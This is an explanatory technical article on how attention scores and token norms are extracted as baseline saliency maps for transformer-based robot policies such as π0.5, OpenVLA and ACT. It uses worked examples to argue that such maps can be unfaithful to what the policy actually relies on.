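# Attention scores and token norms as baseline explanations of transformer-based robot policies

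## What are a transformer-based robot policy and a saliency map of its inputs?

A robot policy is a function that takes a robot's camera images and joint sensor readings, usually with an instruction in words, and returns the robot's next movements. In a transformer-based policy, the function is a transformer, the kind of neural network used in today's language models, trained on recorded demonstrations. The network divides each camera image into small square patches, turns each patch into a vector called a token, and computes the robot's next movements from the tokens.

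Such a policy can have billions of parameters, and an engineer cannot tell from reading them which part of the image a movement depended on. A saliency map is an attempt to show this with a heat map that gives each region of the camera image an importance score. Two kinds of saliency map need almost no extra computation, because they use numbers the policy already computes. One colours each patch by the attention its token receives from other tokens (the attention score), and the other by the length of the token's vector (the token norm). Researchers have used both as baselines, meaning simple methods that more elaborate maps should outperform.

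A robot arm at a table might be given the instruction "pick up the cup". The image from its front camera shows the gripper at the end of the arm, the cup, and the wall behind the table.

### One control step of π0.5

π0.5 is a vision-language-action model (VLA), a policy built on a vision-language model with earlier training on images and text. Black, Brown and colleagues (2025), in *π0.5*, started from PaliGemma, an open model that takes an image and a question and answers in text, and trained it further on a mixture of robot demonstrations and web data. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Embodied Interpretability*, fine-tuned π0.5 to drive a simulated arm and drew attention and token-norm maps from it. In their set-up a control step runs as follows.

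Three cameras (front, overhead and wrist) each provide one colour image. The vision encoder, SigLIP, divides each image into a grid of 16 × 16 patches. *PaliGemma 2* (2024) reports that this type of encoder turns an image 224 pixels wide, cut into patches 14 pixels wide, into 256 tokens, so three cameras produce 768. In the front view, the cup might fill six patches and the wall a hundred.

SigLIP is a transformer in which the patches of an image exchange information. It does not receive the instruction, so its token for a patch of the cup is the same whether the instruction mentions the cup or a spoon next to it. A linear layer then gives the visual tokens the same number of dimensions as the word tokens in Gemma, PaliGemma's language model. Gemma receives the visual tokens, the instruction tokens and, in the design of Black and colleagues, the robot's joint positions written as text. Each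 of these tokens can attend to all the others. Beyer, Steiner and colleagues (2024) chose this arrangement in *PaliGemma* so that the image tokens could change depending on the task.

A second, smaller transformer, called the action expert, produces the movement. It has about 300 million parameters, compared with Gemma's 2 billion, and uses one token for each future time step. These action tokens start as random noise. In each of ten rounds, the action expert computes a correction and adds a tenth of it, until the noise has become a movement. This procedure is called flow matching. The action tokens draw on the visual and word tokens in every round but do not influence them, so the software can process the visual and word tokens once and reuse the result. *π0* (2024) lists timings on a consumer graphics card for the predecessor model, which is divided in the same way: 14 milliseconds to encode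 three images, 32 for the pass through the language model and 27 for the ten rounds.

The policy outputs a chunk of 16 future commands, each with seven joint angles and one value for opening or closing the gripper. The arm carries out the first eight, which takes 0.4 seconds, and the policy then computes a new chunk from fresh images. In the original model, a chunk covers 50 steps, and the model also generates a short subtask such as "pick up the plate" before it computes any movement.

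### OpenVLA and ACT

OpenVLA has no separate action expert. *OpenVLA* (2024) adapts Llama 2, a language model with 7 billion parameters, by dividing the range of each of seven action dimensions into 256 intervals and giving each interval an entry in the model's vocabulary. The model generates a movement as it would generate a sentence, producing seven entries one after another. Its input is a single image per step plus the instruction, according to *What Can RL Bring to VLA Generalization?* (2025). The image patches come before the prompt, as *VLA-Trace* (Shi, Ren and colleagues, 2026) describes, and in Llama 2 a token can draw only on tokens before it. An image token in OpenVLA therefore cannot take up anything from the instruction, unlike an image token in π0.5's language model.

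ACT is older and contains no language model. *Learning Fine-Grained Bimanual Manipulation with Low-Cost Hardware* (2023) uses it to control two arms from camera images and joint positions. Convolutional networks turn the images into features, and a transformer encoder combines these with the joint positions. A transformer decoder then uses cross-attention to draw on the encoder's output and returns a chunk of future commands at once, each with 14 joint positions.

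### Queries, keys, values and the rest of a layer

"Attention" has a narrow meaning in a transformer. In each attention step the network multiplies every token's vector by three learned matrices and obtains three new vectors: a query, a key and a value. The query of one token and the key of another together determine how much of the second token's value flows into the first. For all tokens at once the rule is

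A = softmax(QKᵀ / √d)

- Q holds the queries, one row per token.
- K holds the keys, also one row per token. The small T means that rows and columns change places, so that QKᵀ contains one score (a dot product) for every pair of query and key.
- d is the number of entries in a query or key. Dividing by its square root keeps the scores from growing with that number.
- softmax raises e to the power of each score and divides by the total of the row, which leaves positive shares that add up to 1.
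- A holds these shares, the attention weights. The entry in row i and column j is the share that token i gives to token j.

The network then multiplies A by V, the matrix of values, so that each token receives a weighted average of all the values.

Suppose there are only three tokens, for the gripper, the cup and the wall, and the gripper's query scores 2 against its own key, 1 against the cup's and 0 against the wall's. Softmax turns these scores into weights of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Softmax weights are always positive and always sum to 1, so even the wall, with a score of zero, gets 9% of the gripper token's attention.

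Each layer of a transformer runs several such computations in parallel, called attention heads, each with its own learned matrices. *ROCKET* (2026) reports that OpenVLA's language model has 32 layers with 32 heads each, so one pass through the model produces 1,024 attention matrices. Computing a single number for "the attention on the cup" therefore requires choosing which layers, heads and queries to use.

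Each layer adds the output of attention to the token's existing vector, an addition called the residual connection. A small feed-forward network then processes each token separately, and the layer adds that output too. The vector at each position therefore accumulates the outputs of all the layers so far.

Layer normalisation keeps the input to each attention or feed-forward step at a manageable scale. Before the step, the network copies the token's vector, subtracts the mean of its entries, divides by their standard deviation, and applies a learned scale and offset. Two vectors that point in the same direction but differ in length become nearly identical after this. The normalisation changes only the copy, so the running sum keeps its length. The action expert in π0.5 uses a variant called RMSNorm, which skips the subtraction.

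After a few layers, the token at a wall patch can contain information about the cup and the gripper as well as the wall. A map made from late-layer tokens still shows that token's score at the wall patch.

### The trouble with the wall

Developers train these policies by imitation, adjusting the parameters until the policy assigns high probability to the demonstrated action given the same images and instruction. This objective doesn't specify which parts of the image the policy should use. If the cup stood in the same place relative to a stain on the wall in every demonstration, the stain predicts the gripper's path as well as the cup does, and a policy that relies on the stain can succeed in every training scene. The same policy may miss the cup when the table is in another room. Zhang and colleagues call the parts of the image that play no physical role in the task, such as wall colours,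 reflections and stray objects, nuisance regions.

It is harder to establish how often policies fail for this reason. The π0.5 that Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned succeeded in 59% of trials on the 18 tasks in its training set and in 24% on 23 other tasks. The other tasks also require different movements and objects, so the drop can't be attributed to the background alone. Shi and colleagues cite more direct evidence from several earlier studies, in which changing the background or adding distractor objects disturbed VLAs.

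Encouragingly, Black and colleagues found that π0.5 generally performed better in unfamiliar rooms as they increased the number of places in its mobile-robot training data from 3 to 104. The version trained on 104 places did about as well as one trained on data from the test homes. We would expect this if variety makes any single wall useless as a cue, but more homes also bring more kinds of cups, which could account for some of the improvement.

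An engineer who wants to know about the wall before deployment could try the robot in many rooms, but this takes time. Black and colleagues ran ten trials per task and policy in most of their comparisons, and a single trial can last several minutes. A failed trial also doesn't show what caused the failure, which could be the wall, the lighting or an awkward cup. Behavioural tests can also be designed to check for a specific shortcut. In one such test, Black and colleagues put five objects in front of the robot and placed the one named in the instruction further away than the other four, so that a policy that ignored the instruction would pick correctly only about 20% of the time. But somebody has to think of a shortcut before they can build a test for it, and a map of what the policy relies on would help with the shortcuts nobody thought of.

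### Faithful maps and plausible maps

To draw a saliency map over the front view is to claim that the policy's choice of movement depended more on the bright regions than on the dark ones. The map is faithful to the extent that its scores match what the policy's output depends on. It is plausible if it looks sensible to a person, which for "pick up the cup" means that the gripper and cup are bright and the wall is dark.

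A map of a sound policy can be faithful and also look right. For the policy that relies on the stain, the faithful map is bright on the wall and looks broken. A map that is bright on the cup looks fine, but if the engineer trusted it, the robot would leave the lab with a defect. Judging maps by their looks therefore favours the wrong one in the case the engineer is worried about.

If a saliency map highlights a wall, either the policy relies on the wall or the map is wrong, and the map alone can't show which. Zhang and colleagues cite earlier work which found that attention scores in VLAs fall mostly on irrelevant regions such as the background. They treat this as a sign that the policies may have memorised spurious correlations. That may be so, but the same pattern would also appear if the policies were sound and attention were a poor measure of what they rely on.

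An intervention, which deliberately changes part of the input and holds everything else fixed, can better show whether that part matters to the policy. For example, one can repaint the wall in the camera image, start the action expert from the same noise, and compare the two chunks of commands. If the joint angles barely change, the wall's paint did not matter to the policy at that moment, even if the saliency map highlights the wall. The test is imperfect because an edited image may look unlike anything in the training data, which could itself change the policy's output. But it does measure how much the input affects the action. Zhang and colleagues used interventions to build their own map, the Interventional Significance Score, by blurring random regions and measuring how far the predicted action shifts.

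### What a baseline is for

To judge a new kind of saliency map, readers need a baseline, which is a trivial map tested on the same images with the same measure. Even if the new map's scores track the policy's behaviour fairly well, the trivial map's scores might track it just as well. Attention scores and token norms come from a single run of the policy, so a method that needs many runs should improve on them enough to justify the extra computation.

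Disagreeing with a baseline does not make a new saliency map better, because the baseline may itself be wrong. Beating a weak baseline is also only weak evidence that the map is good. Attention scores from a different layer, or with different queries, are a different baseline and might have done better or worse. Zhang and colleagues took both of their baselines from SigLIP, at a point where the instruction to pick up the cup has not yet reached the visual tokens.

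## How is an attention map extracted from a robot policy?

An attention map reduces many attention matrices to one number per image patch. The person making the map must choose which matrices to use, which rows to read and how to combine them. Different choices can produce opposite maps of the same image.

### From weights to colours

The procedure is much the same for every transformer policy:

1. Choose a module, a layer and a set of queries. In π0.5 the module could be SigLIP, Gemma or the action expert. The queries are the tokens whose attention the map will show, such as the image patches, the words of the instruction or the action tokens.
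2. Run the policy on one observation and record the attention weights in the chosen layer, one matrix per head.
3. Average the matrices over the heads.
4. Sum or average the rows of the chosen queries, which leaves one number per token.
5. Drop the numbers for tokens that don't stand for an image patch, such as words. Zhang and colleagues also drop registers, extra tokens in some vision encoders that have no position in the image.
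6. Arrange the remaining numbers in the patch grid, which is 16 × 16 for each camera in π0.5.
7. Enlarge the grid to the size of the image. Zhang and colleagues use bilinear interpolation, which gives each pixel a weighted average of the four nearest patch scores.
8. Convert the numbers to colours and lay them over the image.

Averaging over heads can hide a specialised head. If one of eight heads gives the cup a weight of 0.8 and the other seven give it 0, the average is 0.1, the same as if all eight had given it 0.1.

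The last two steps make the map look more precise than it is. An image 224 pixels wide has 50,176 pixels, but the map has only 256 scores. Halfway between a cup patch that scores 0.6 and a wall patch that scores 1.8, interpolation produces a score of 1.2, which belongs to neither patch. Shi and colleagues avoid this by measuring on the patch grid itself. If the software also stretches the colours of every map so that the lowest score is blue and the highest is red, a nearly flat map appears to vary as much as a sharply peaked one.

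Some policies have ready-made tools for extracting attention maps. For ACT, *src.attention_maps package* documents a wrapper that returns the action along with one attention map per camera image. By default, it overlays the maps on the images at half opacity. It can also draw a border for proprioception (the robot's joint readings), presumably because attention to these readings has no natural place in a camera image. The tool's package page, *physical ai interpretability*, describes how to run it on recorded episodes without a robot connected, so an engineer can review a failed trial.

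### Attention received inside the vision encoder

For their attention baseline, Zhang and colleagues chose the last block of SigLIP and used all the image patches as queries. The score of patch i is

S_i = Σ_j Ā_ji

where Ā is the attention matrix after averaging over heads, and the sum runs over all patches j. This is the total of column i, or all the attention that patch i receives from every patch, including itself. They compare it to the popularity of a node in a network.

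Suppose the image has only three patches, showing the gripper, the cup and the wall. The first three rows below give their attention weights, averaged across heads. The last row gives the weights for an action token later in the policy, which for simplicity attends only to these three patches.

| Query | Gripper | Cup | Wall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gripper patch | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| Cup patch | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
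| Wall patch | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.8 |
| Total received from the patches | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1.8 |
| Action token | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.1 |

The wall ranks first by column totals, with three times the cup's score, but last by the action token's weights, with a quarter of the cup's weight. Researchers call both sets of scores "the attention map". The two rankings are compatible because the column totals measure how much the patches attend to one another inside the encoder, while the action token's weights, in the last row, measure how much that token attends to each patch afterwards.

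Nearly half of the wall's total is attention from the wall patch to itself. Without that, the totals would be 0.3, 0.3 and 1.0, so the wall would still come first. In a real image, the background also supplies many of the queries. Each row adds up to 1, so each patch contributes one unit of attention. In a front view with six cup patches and a hundred wall patches, the wall patches contribute 100 of the image's 256 units and the cup patches 6. A patch's score in this kind of map therefore depends heavily on what the background patches attend to.

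Comparing column totals also requires that all the patches can attend to each other. Zhang and colleagues cite this property to justify the sum. It holds in π0.5 but not in OpenVLA's language model, where a token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens. If the gripper, cup and wall came in that order and each token spread its attention evenly over the tokens it could attend to, the totals would be 1.83, 0.83 and 0.33. With 256 tokens, the first would get about 6.1 and the last about 0.004. The map would have a bright top edge only because the model reads those patches first.

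### From the instruction to the image

With the words of the instruction as queries, the map shows where in the image those words attend. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *DTP*, use such a map to find the part of the image that matters for the task, so that they can remove strongly attended tokens elsewhere. The relevance of image token v is

R_v = (1 / (|C| · |P| · H)) Σ_c Σ_p Σ_h A_h^c[p, v]

- C is the set of layers they selected, and |C| is how many there are.
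- P is the set of prompt tokens.
- H is the number of heads.
- A_h^c[p, v] is the weight that prompt token p gives to image token v in head h of layer c.

The formula counts every prompt token equally. For "pick up the cup", suppose the token for "cup" gives the cup patch a weight of 0.4 and the other three words give it 0.02 each. The average is 0.115, so most of the signal from the one informative word is lost. Shi and colleagues instead draw a separate map for each word, which preserves that signal but gives the reader several maps to interpret.

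The order of the tokens determines whether this kind of map is possible. UniVLA, one of the three policies that Li and colleagues tested, places the image after the prompt, so its prompt tokens can't attend to the image. For UniVLA, they replace the attention weight with the cosine similarity between the embeddings of the prompt and image tokens, which measures how closely the two vectors point in the same direction. The resulting heat map looks like the others but doesn't use attention weights.

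Li and colleagues also dim the corners of the map and smooth it with a Gaussian filter to suppress artefacts and favour the centre of the image. This is reasonable for finding objects on a table, but it makes the map less trustworthy as an explanation of the policy, because a policy that relied on a stain near the edge of the image would look better than it is.

### From the action to the image

A map of what the movement itself draws on needs the action tokens as queries. The plainest recipe comes from Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *SAFE-Pruner*, a method that speeds up VLAs by discarding image tokens. At a single layer, they compute

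S_v = (1 / (H · T)) Σ_h Σ_t A_h[t, v]

where T is the number of action tokens, and t runs over them.

As Ma and colleagues write it, the softmax behind A runs over the image tokens only, so the image weights add up to 1 in every head, even one that attends almost entirely to words. Compared with a softmax over all tokens, this changes only the scale of the map for one head and one query, but it can change the ranking of image tokens when several heads are averaged. Suppose the image has only two tokens, a cup and a wall. One head gives the cup 0.8 and the wall 0.1, and a second, which puts nearly all of its attention on the instruction, gives them 0.002 and 0.018. The plain averages are 0.40 for the cup and 0.06 for the wall. If each head's image weights are first scaled to add up to 1, the averages become 0.49 and 0.51, and the wall ranks first.

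Li and colleagues go the other way and give more influence to layers that attend more to the image. For each action token j they compute

A_j = Σ_l w^l A_j^l

where A_j^l is that token's attention to the image in layer l, and w^l is the proportion of visual attention in that layer. If the layer maps enter the sum unscaled, the layer's attention to the image counts twice, once in the map and once in its weight. A layer with 60% of its attention on the image would then contribute a hundred times as much as a layer with 6%.

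Yang, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *ATA*, read a single row. Their query is the last token in the sequence, on the grounds that it usually gathers context from everything before it, and they average its weights over the heads of one layer. They then subtract the mean μ of the map, divide by its standard deviation σ, and pass the result through a sigmoid function, which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1:

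M_v = sigmoid((S_v − μ) / σ)

A patch with an average score gets 0.5, and a patch two standard deviations above the average gets 0.88. Yang and colleagues use M as a mask that fades low-scoring parts of the camera image towards a neutral colour such as grey, then run the policy again on the altered image. The standardisation suits a mask, which needs some bright and some dark areas. It also erases the original scale, so even differences in the fourth decimal place produce a picture with strong contrast.

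Shi and colleagues average the attention over all action positions at each step of a trial. In describing the heat map, they do not say how they combined the layers and heads. Anyone repeating the measurement would need to know this, because the choice of layer can matter a great deal. Ma and colleagues found that attention in OpenVLA-OFT, a variant of OpenVLA that outputs continuous actions in parallel, is broad and scattered in the early layers and focused in the late ones. In *Look Before Acting*, Luo, Chen and colleagues (2026) report the reverse for OpenVLA, π0 and a model of their own, with attention concentrated on the arm and the object in the early layers and increasingly diffuse in later ones. They therefore average action-to-image attention from shallow layers only.

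The two findings may be compatible, since they come from different models and Luo and colleagues base their layer-by-layer pictures on gradients rather than raw attention weights, although they discuss the pictures as attention. Either way, we can infer little about the surrounding layers from one clean-looking layer.

### Multiplying the layers together

All of these formulas treat the token at the cup's position as representing only the cup, although earlier layers have mixed in information from other patches. Abnar and Zuidema proposed attention rollout to trace this mixture back to the original input tokens in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers* (2020). They developed it on language models, and researchers later extended it to vision models, according to *Understanding Video Transformers for Segmentation* (2023).

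Rollout first adjusts each layer's attention matrix to account for the residual connection, which carries a token's old vector forward. *Measuring the Mixing of Contextual Information in the Transformer* (2022) gives the adjustment as

Â^l = 0.5 A^l + 0.5 I

where I is the identity matrix, with ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Half of each token's new content thus comes from its own old vector and half from attention. Rollout then multiplies the adjusted matrices of all L layers:

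R = Â^L · … · Â^2 · Â^1

Row i of R contains each input token's share in the final token i. The multiplication computes this share by multiplying the weights along each path through the network and adding the products for all paths with the same start and end. For example, a path from the wall to the gripper by way of the cup contributes the product of the weights of its two steps.

In the three-patch example, the gripper's adjusted row is 0.65, 0.10 and 0.25. After two layers with the same weights it is about 0.45, 0.14 and 0.41, so that 41% of the gripper's token now traces back to the wall. Let the action token read the three patches at this point, with its weights of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1. Traced back to the original patches, its attention comes to 0.29 for the gripper, 0.26 for the cup and 0.45 for the wall. The wall ranked last in the raw map of the same action token, and here it ranks first.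 (Including the action token's own residual connection would halve all three numbers and leave their order unchanged.)

The raw map was not necessarily wrong. *Understanding Video Transformers for Segmentation* notes that rollout assumes the identities of the input tokens combine linearly in proportion to the attention weights. Rollout leaves out the value vectors, which real layers multiply by the attention weights, and the feed-forward network. Its even split between a token's old vector and the attention output is also a convention. If attention actually added only a little to each token, the wall would have contributed much less to the gripper's token.

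Some evidence favours rollout over raw attention. Abnar and Zuidema found that it correlated better with blank-out scores, which measure how the output changes when input tokens are hidden, and with gradients of the output with respect to the input. *Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization* (2020) objects that Abnar and Zuidema ran no benchmark in which the correct relevance scores came from outside the network. That would matter for judging whether the maps look right to people, but the network's own response to a hidden token is a sensible standard for faithfulness. However, the evidence is from language models, and a policy that outputs joint angles may behave differently.

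The same paper by Abnar and Zuidema also describes a much slower method, attention flow, which treats each attention weight as the capacity of a pipe and computes how much could flow from an input token to a later one. Later variants keep the multiplication but first weight each layer by gradients and relevance scores, as in *Better Explain Transformers by Illuminating Important Information* (Song, Cui and colleagues, 2024).

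To trace attention in a robot policy back to patches that contain only their own pixels, the rollout must also multiply in the vision encoder's attention matrices. A rollout through Gemma alone stops at SigLIP's output tokens, which already mix information from different patches.

### Fused code, several cameras and repeated rounds

Step 2 of the procedure often fails on the first attempt because many implementations use fused attention code such as FlashAttention. This code computes the weighted averages directly from queries, keys and values without storing the full matrix of weights, so there are no weights to record. Yang and colleagues compute the similarity between queries and keys separately, while the fused code continues to run the policy at full speed.

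Recomputing the attention weights takes little computation if the map needs only a few rows. A model with 1,024 heads and 256 image tokens has about 67 million weights among the image tokens alone, but only about 262,000 from a single query to the image. The recomputed weights are correct only if the calculation uses the same scaling and masking as the model and takes the queries and keys after the model has added position information. An engineer can check this by multiplying the recomputed weights by the values and comparing the product with the layer's output.

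When a policy uses several cameras, attention maps from different views aren't always comparable. SigLIP processes each camera's image separately, so the column totals in the encoder add up to 256 for each of the front, wrist and overhead views. A map from the encoder therefore can't show that the policy relied mostly on the wrist camera. An action token in π0.5 divides its attention over all 768 image tokens in one softmax, so the totals for the three cameras are comparable, and so are their maps if they share a colour scale.

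When a policy predicts a chunk of actions, the user must also choose which action tokens to include in the map. In the set-up of Zhang and colleagues, an average over all 16 action tokens would give half its weight to commands that the robot never executes. A command to approach the cup may well also draw on different patches than a command to close the gripper. The ACT wrapper in *src.attention_maps package* lets the user pick a single decoder token. Li and colleagues compute a new map for every action token, and their policies can generate hundreds or thousands of tokens in one episode.

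Flow-matching policies also repeat the attention computation over several rounds as they turn noise into an action. In π0.5, ten rounds with 16 action tokens produce 160 rows of attention weights for each head in each layer. The keys of the image tokens stay the same, but the queries change each round. A map from the first round shows where the action tokens attend when they are nearly random, and a map from the last round shows where they attend when the movement is almost finished. Averaging over all ten rounds mixes early and late attention.

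Two runs on the same observation can also give different action-to-image maps, unless both start from the same random noise. The noise doesn't affect maps from SigLIP, because it enters later.

### A map from the encoder cannot follow the instruction

The instruction also enters after SigLIP. Let x be the camera image and ℓ the instruction. Every attention weight in SigLIP is a function of x and of parameters that stay fixed while the robot works, and so is every column total. For any two instructions,

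S(x, ℓ₁) = S(x, ℓ₂)

One of the tasks in Zhang and colleagues is "stack the other cups on top of the red cup". Suppose an engineer changes "red" to "blue" but keeps the same image. A policy that follows the instruction now has to leave a different cup in place, so its movement should depend on the image in a different way. The encoder's map stays exactly the same, so if the policy follows the instruction, the map can't be faithful in both cases.

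Zhang and colleagues explain their choice of layer differently, writing that the last block captures "the most abstract semantic features aligned with the language instruction". In the same appendix, they state that they take the weights from SigLIP before the image and text are combined. Taken literally, the two statements are incompatible, because no information about the instruction has reached that layer.

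A weaker version of the claim is more plausible. SigLIP learned from images paired with text, so its features, perhaps especially those in its last layers, tend to correspond to things people describe in words. Training on robot demonstrations could also make cups and drawers more prominent, if it changed the encoder at all. But the features would then be aligned with language or robot tasks only in general, which can make both cups stand out from the wall but can't single out the one the instruction names.

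The problem is easy to miss because different instructions usually come with different scenes. The encoder maps for "close the jar" and "open the drawer" will then differ simply because the images differ. If the jar happens to be bright in one map and the drawer in the other, the maps appear to depend on the instruction. Running the policy on the same image with two different instructions is enough to expose the problem.

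The same argument applies to attention among OpenVLA's image tokens, even deep inside the language model, because these tokens come before the prompt. Queries from the prompt or action tokens can respond to a change of instruction. In Gemma, π0.5's language model, queries from the image tokens can too, and Zhang and colleagues could have applied their column totals to those tokens without changing the formula.

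## How is a token-norm map extracted, and what can a norm tell us?

A token-norm map colours each patch by the length of its token's vector. It does not use queries, heads or attention matrices, so it works even when fused attention code does not store the attention weights. The only choice is where in the network to measure the vectors, and the meaning of the lengths depends on that choice.

### From vectors to a map

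Zhang and colleagues take the output vectors of SigLIP and compute, for each token i,

S_i = ‖z_i‖ = √(Σ_d z_id²)

where z_id is entry d of the token's vector z_i, and the sum runs over all D entries. This is the vector's L2 norm, its length in the ordinary geometric sense. They then arrange the lengths in the patch grid and enlarge the grid to the size of the image, as they do with attention scores.

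Suppose the vectors had only two entries, with (3, 4) for the gripper, (1, 3) for the cup and (10, 30) for the wall. Their lengths would be 5, 3.2 and 31.6, and the wall would be the brightest part of the map.

The attention totals in SigLIP add up to 256 for every camera, but token norms have no fixed sum. Because the same encoder processes all three views, an engineer can compare norms between the front and wrist cameras if both maps share a colour scale. Like the SigLIP attention map, the norm map stays the same when the instruction changes.

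Reducing a vector to its length discards its direction. The vectors (3, 4) and (5, 0) have the same length, although the network may process them quite differently. A few large entries can also dominate the length, because each entry is squared before summing. A vector with 1,151 entries of 1 and one entry of 100 has a length of about 106, but without the large entry its length would be about 34. A patch may therefore appear bright on the map mainly because of one dimension out of more than a thousand.

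Zhang and colleagues justify the score by assuming that a vector's magnitude correlates with its "informational content or activation intensity". In discussing the resulting maps, they also describe the norm as a measure of computational allocation. This can't be literally true, because every patch passes through the same blocks and undergoes the same number of multiplications.

A token's norm is also only loosely related to activation intensity. The token's vector is the sum of the outputs of all the blocks, so its length depends on whether those outputs point the same way. If two blocks each add (3, 0), the vector has length 6, but if one adds (3, 0) and the other adds (−3, 0), it has length 0, even though both blocks were just as active.

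They also hypothesise that tokens with larger norms influence later layers more strongly because of layer normalisation and residual connections. These two mechanisms have opposite effects on the norm.

### Layer normalisation removes the length

Gemma uses RMSNorm, which divides a vector by the root mean square of its entries:

RMSNorm(x) = g ⊙ x / √((1/D) Σ_d x_d² + ε)

- g is a learned gain, one number per dimension.
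- ⊙ multiplies two vectors entry by entry.
- ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero.

If we leave out g and ε, the normalisation divides each vector by its root mean square. The cup's vector (1, 3) has a root mean square of √5, or about 2.24, and becomes (0.45, 1.34). The wall's vector (10, 30) has a root mean square of about 22.4 and also becomes (0.45, 1.34). Multiplying a vector by any positive number multiplies its root mean square by the same number, so the two cancel. The same cancellation occurs in ordinary layer normalisation.

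Gemma computes its queries, keys and values from these normalised copies. Multiplying the cup's token by ten where it enters Gemma would therefore increase its norm tenfold without changing its key or value in the first attention step. The other tokens would give it the same attention and receive the same information from it.

### A longer vector turns less

Length starts to matter when the layer adds the output of attention to the original, unnormalised vector. Suppose attention adds (3, −1) to the cup's token. The token changes from (1, 3) to (4, 2), and its normalised copy changes from (0.45, 1.34) to (1.26, 0.63). If the token had been ten times as long, the same update would have changed it from (10, 30) to (13, 29), and its normalised copy would have changed only from (0.45, 1.34) to (0.58, 1.29).

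For an update u at right angles to the token x, as in this example, the angle θ by which the token turns is given by

tan θ = ‖u‖ / ‖x‖

The short token turns by 45 degrees and the long one by less than 6. The difference persists over several layers. In a space with more dimensions, ten updates of this size, all at right angles to the token and to each other, would turn the short token by about 72 degrees and the long one by about 18.

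A long token therefore keeps its original content for more layers. This partly supports the hypothesis, because later layers can still use what SigLIP encoded at that patch. However, the token also absorbs less information from the instruction and other patches. If the policy has to pick the red cup out of several, the useful tokens may be those that changed most in response to the word "red". A long token from a patch of wall can also pass through all of Gemma unchanged without the action tokens attending to it.

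We can't infer from a token's length alone whether it influences the movement. An engineer could test this by doubling the length of one visual token at Gemma's input, starting the action expert from the same noise, and measuring how much the commands change. Repeating the test for cup and wall patches would show whether length has an effect separate from what the vector represents.

### Three places to measure

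Zhang and colleagues call the vectors they measure "final output embeddings", which could refer to several points in the encoder. Hugging Face's *openpi-oft/src/openpi/models/siglip.py*, a copy of the encoder's code from openpi (public software for running π0 and related policies), shows the order of operations. In the version of SigLIP that π0 uses, a token has 1,152 entries and passes through 27 blocks. The encoder then applies a final layer normalisation, and a linear layer converts the result to the width of Gemma's tokens. In the π0 model file from the same Hugging Face copy, Gemma receives this linear layer's output.

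An engineer could measure the length at any of three points:

| Point of measurement | What differences in length reflect | Does this length reach Gemma? |
|---|---|---|
| After the last block | How far the outputs of the blocks add up or cancel | No, the final normalisation removes it |
| After the final normalisation | The token's direction, combined with the learned gain and bias | Only as altered by the linear layer |
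| After the linear layer | The same, combined with the linear layer's weights | Yes |

The length after the last block can't directly have the effect that Zhang and colleagues propose. If two tokens had the same direction at this point but one were ten times as long, Gemma would receive practically identical tokens. The length could still be correlated with influence if patches that matter to the policy happened to have long vectors, but that would need separate evidence.

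Measuring after the final normalisation causes a different problem. Layer normalisation gives the entries of each vector a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, so their squares add up to D. If the learned gain is 1 in every dimension and the learned bias is 0, then

‖z_i‖ = √D

for every token in every image, apart from the tiny effect of ε. With 1,152 entries, all the lengths are about 33.9, and the map contains no information about the image.

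In a trained encoder, the gain and bias usually differ from these values. The length becomes

‖z_i‖ = √(Σ_d (g_d x̂_id + b_d)²)

where x̂_id is the normalised entry, g_d the gain and b_d the bias. The gain and bias are the same for every patch, so any difference in length comes from the direction of the normalised vector.

A four-dimensional example shows this. Suppose the image and the 27 blocks are fixed, and the normalised vectors are (1.41, −1.41, 0, 0) for the cup and (1, −1, 1, −1) for the wall, both of length 2. If the gain is 2 in the first dimension and 1 elsewhere, the cup's vector becomes 3.16 long and the wall's 2.65, so the cup is brighter. If the gain of 2 is in the third dimension instead, the cup's length stays at 2 while the wall's is again 2.65, so the wall is brighter.

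Such a map might still be useful, because training sets the gains and may have raised them for features that help the policy. But the next linear layer can shrink a high-gain feature or combine it with others so that they cancel.

If the gains are all close to 1 and the biases close to 0, the map is nearly flat, although stretching the colour scale could hide this. A flat map also distorts any measure that sums scores over the background. In a front view where 100 of the 256 patches show wall, the wall receives about 39% of the total only because it covers 39% of the image.

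A token's length after the linear layer is the most relevant to the hypothesis, because Gemma's first layers update the vector that the linear layer outputs. But the linear layer may lengthen a token for reasons that have little to do with the task. Its weights stretch some directions more than others, and Gemma's keys and values may barely use the directions it stretches.

Zhang and colleagues do not say which of these points they used. The wording of their recipe best fits the vectors after the final normalisation, since the encoder in this code returns those, but it could also describe the other two. Their discussion of the maps places the scores in the "VLM expert", a name they otherwise use for Gemma, but their description of the extraction is more specific and names SigLIP, so SigLIP is the more likely source.

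The right point for recording the vectors also differs between models that use the same encoder. In *Fix*, Addair helped correct model-serving software that had applied SigLIP's final normalisation for LLaVA-Next, a vision-language model that expects the vectors from before that step. The same correction included a separate adjustment for PaliGemma. Code that records "the encoder's output" in two models may therefore map different quantities, so a description of a norm map should name the exact operation after which the vectors were recorded.

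### Weighting attention by the length of the value

A length can be more informative when it belongs to the vector that one token actually passes to another. An attention weight only gives the share of a value that flows between two tokens, and a large share of a very short vector adds little. Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, proposed measuring the product instead. The output of attention for token i is

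y_i = Σ_j α_ij f(x_j)

where α_ij is the weight that token i gives to token j. The vector f(x_j) is token j's value after the layer's output matrix has converted it back to the width of a token. The contribution of token j to token i then has the length

‖α_ij f(x_j)‖ = α_ij ‖f(x_j)‖

Suppose a query gives a weight of 0.8 to a token whose converted value, f(x), has length 0.1, and a weight of 0.1 to a token whose f(x) has length 2. The contributions are 0.08 and 0.2, so the second token contributes two and a half times as much with an eighth of the attention. Kobayashi and colleagues examined the weight, the length of f(x) and their product, which shows whether a small contribution comes from a low weight, a short f(x) or both.

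The correction can reverse a map's ranking. In the earlier example, an action token gave the gripper, cup and wall weights of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1. If their converted values had lengths of 0.2, 0.5 and 3, their contributions would be 0.10, 0.20 and 0.30, and the wall would move from last place to first.

The length of f(x) differs from the token norm that Zhang and colleagues use. SigLIP and Gemma compute values from normalised copies of the tokens, so the tokens (1, 3) and (10, 30) have the same f(x) under RMSNorm. A patch with a long vector in the running sum can therefore pass on much less than a patch with a short one.

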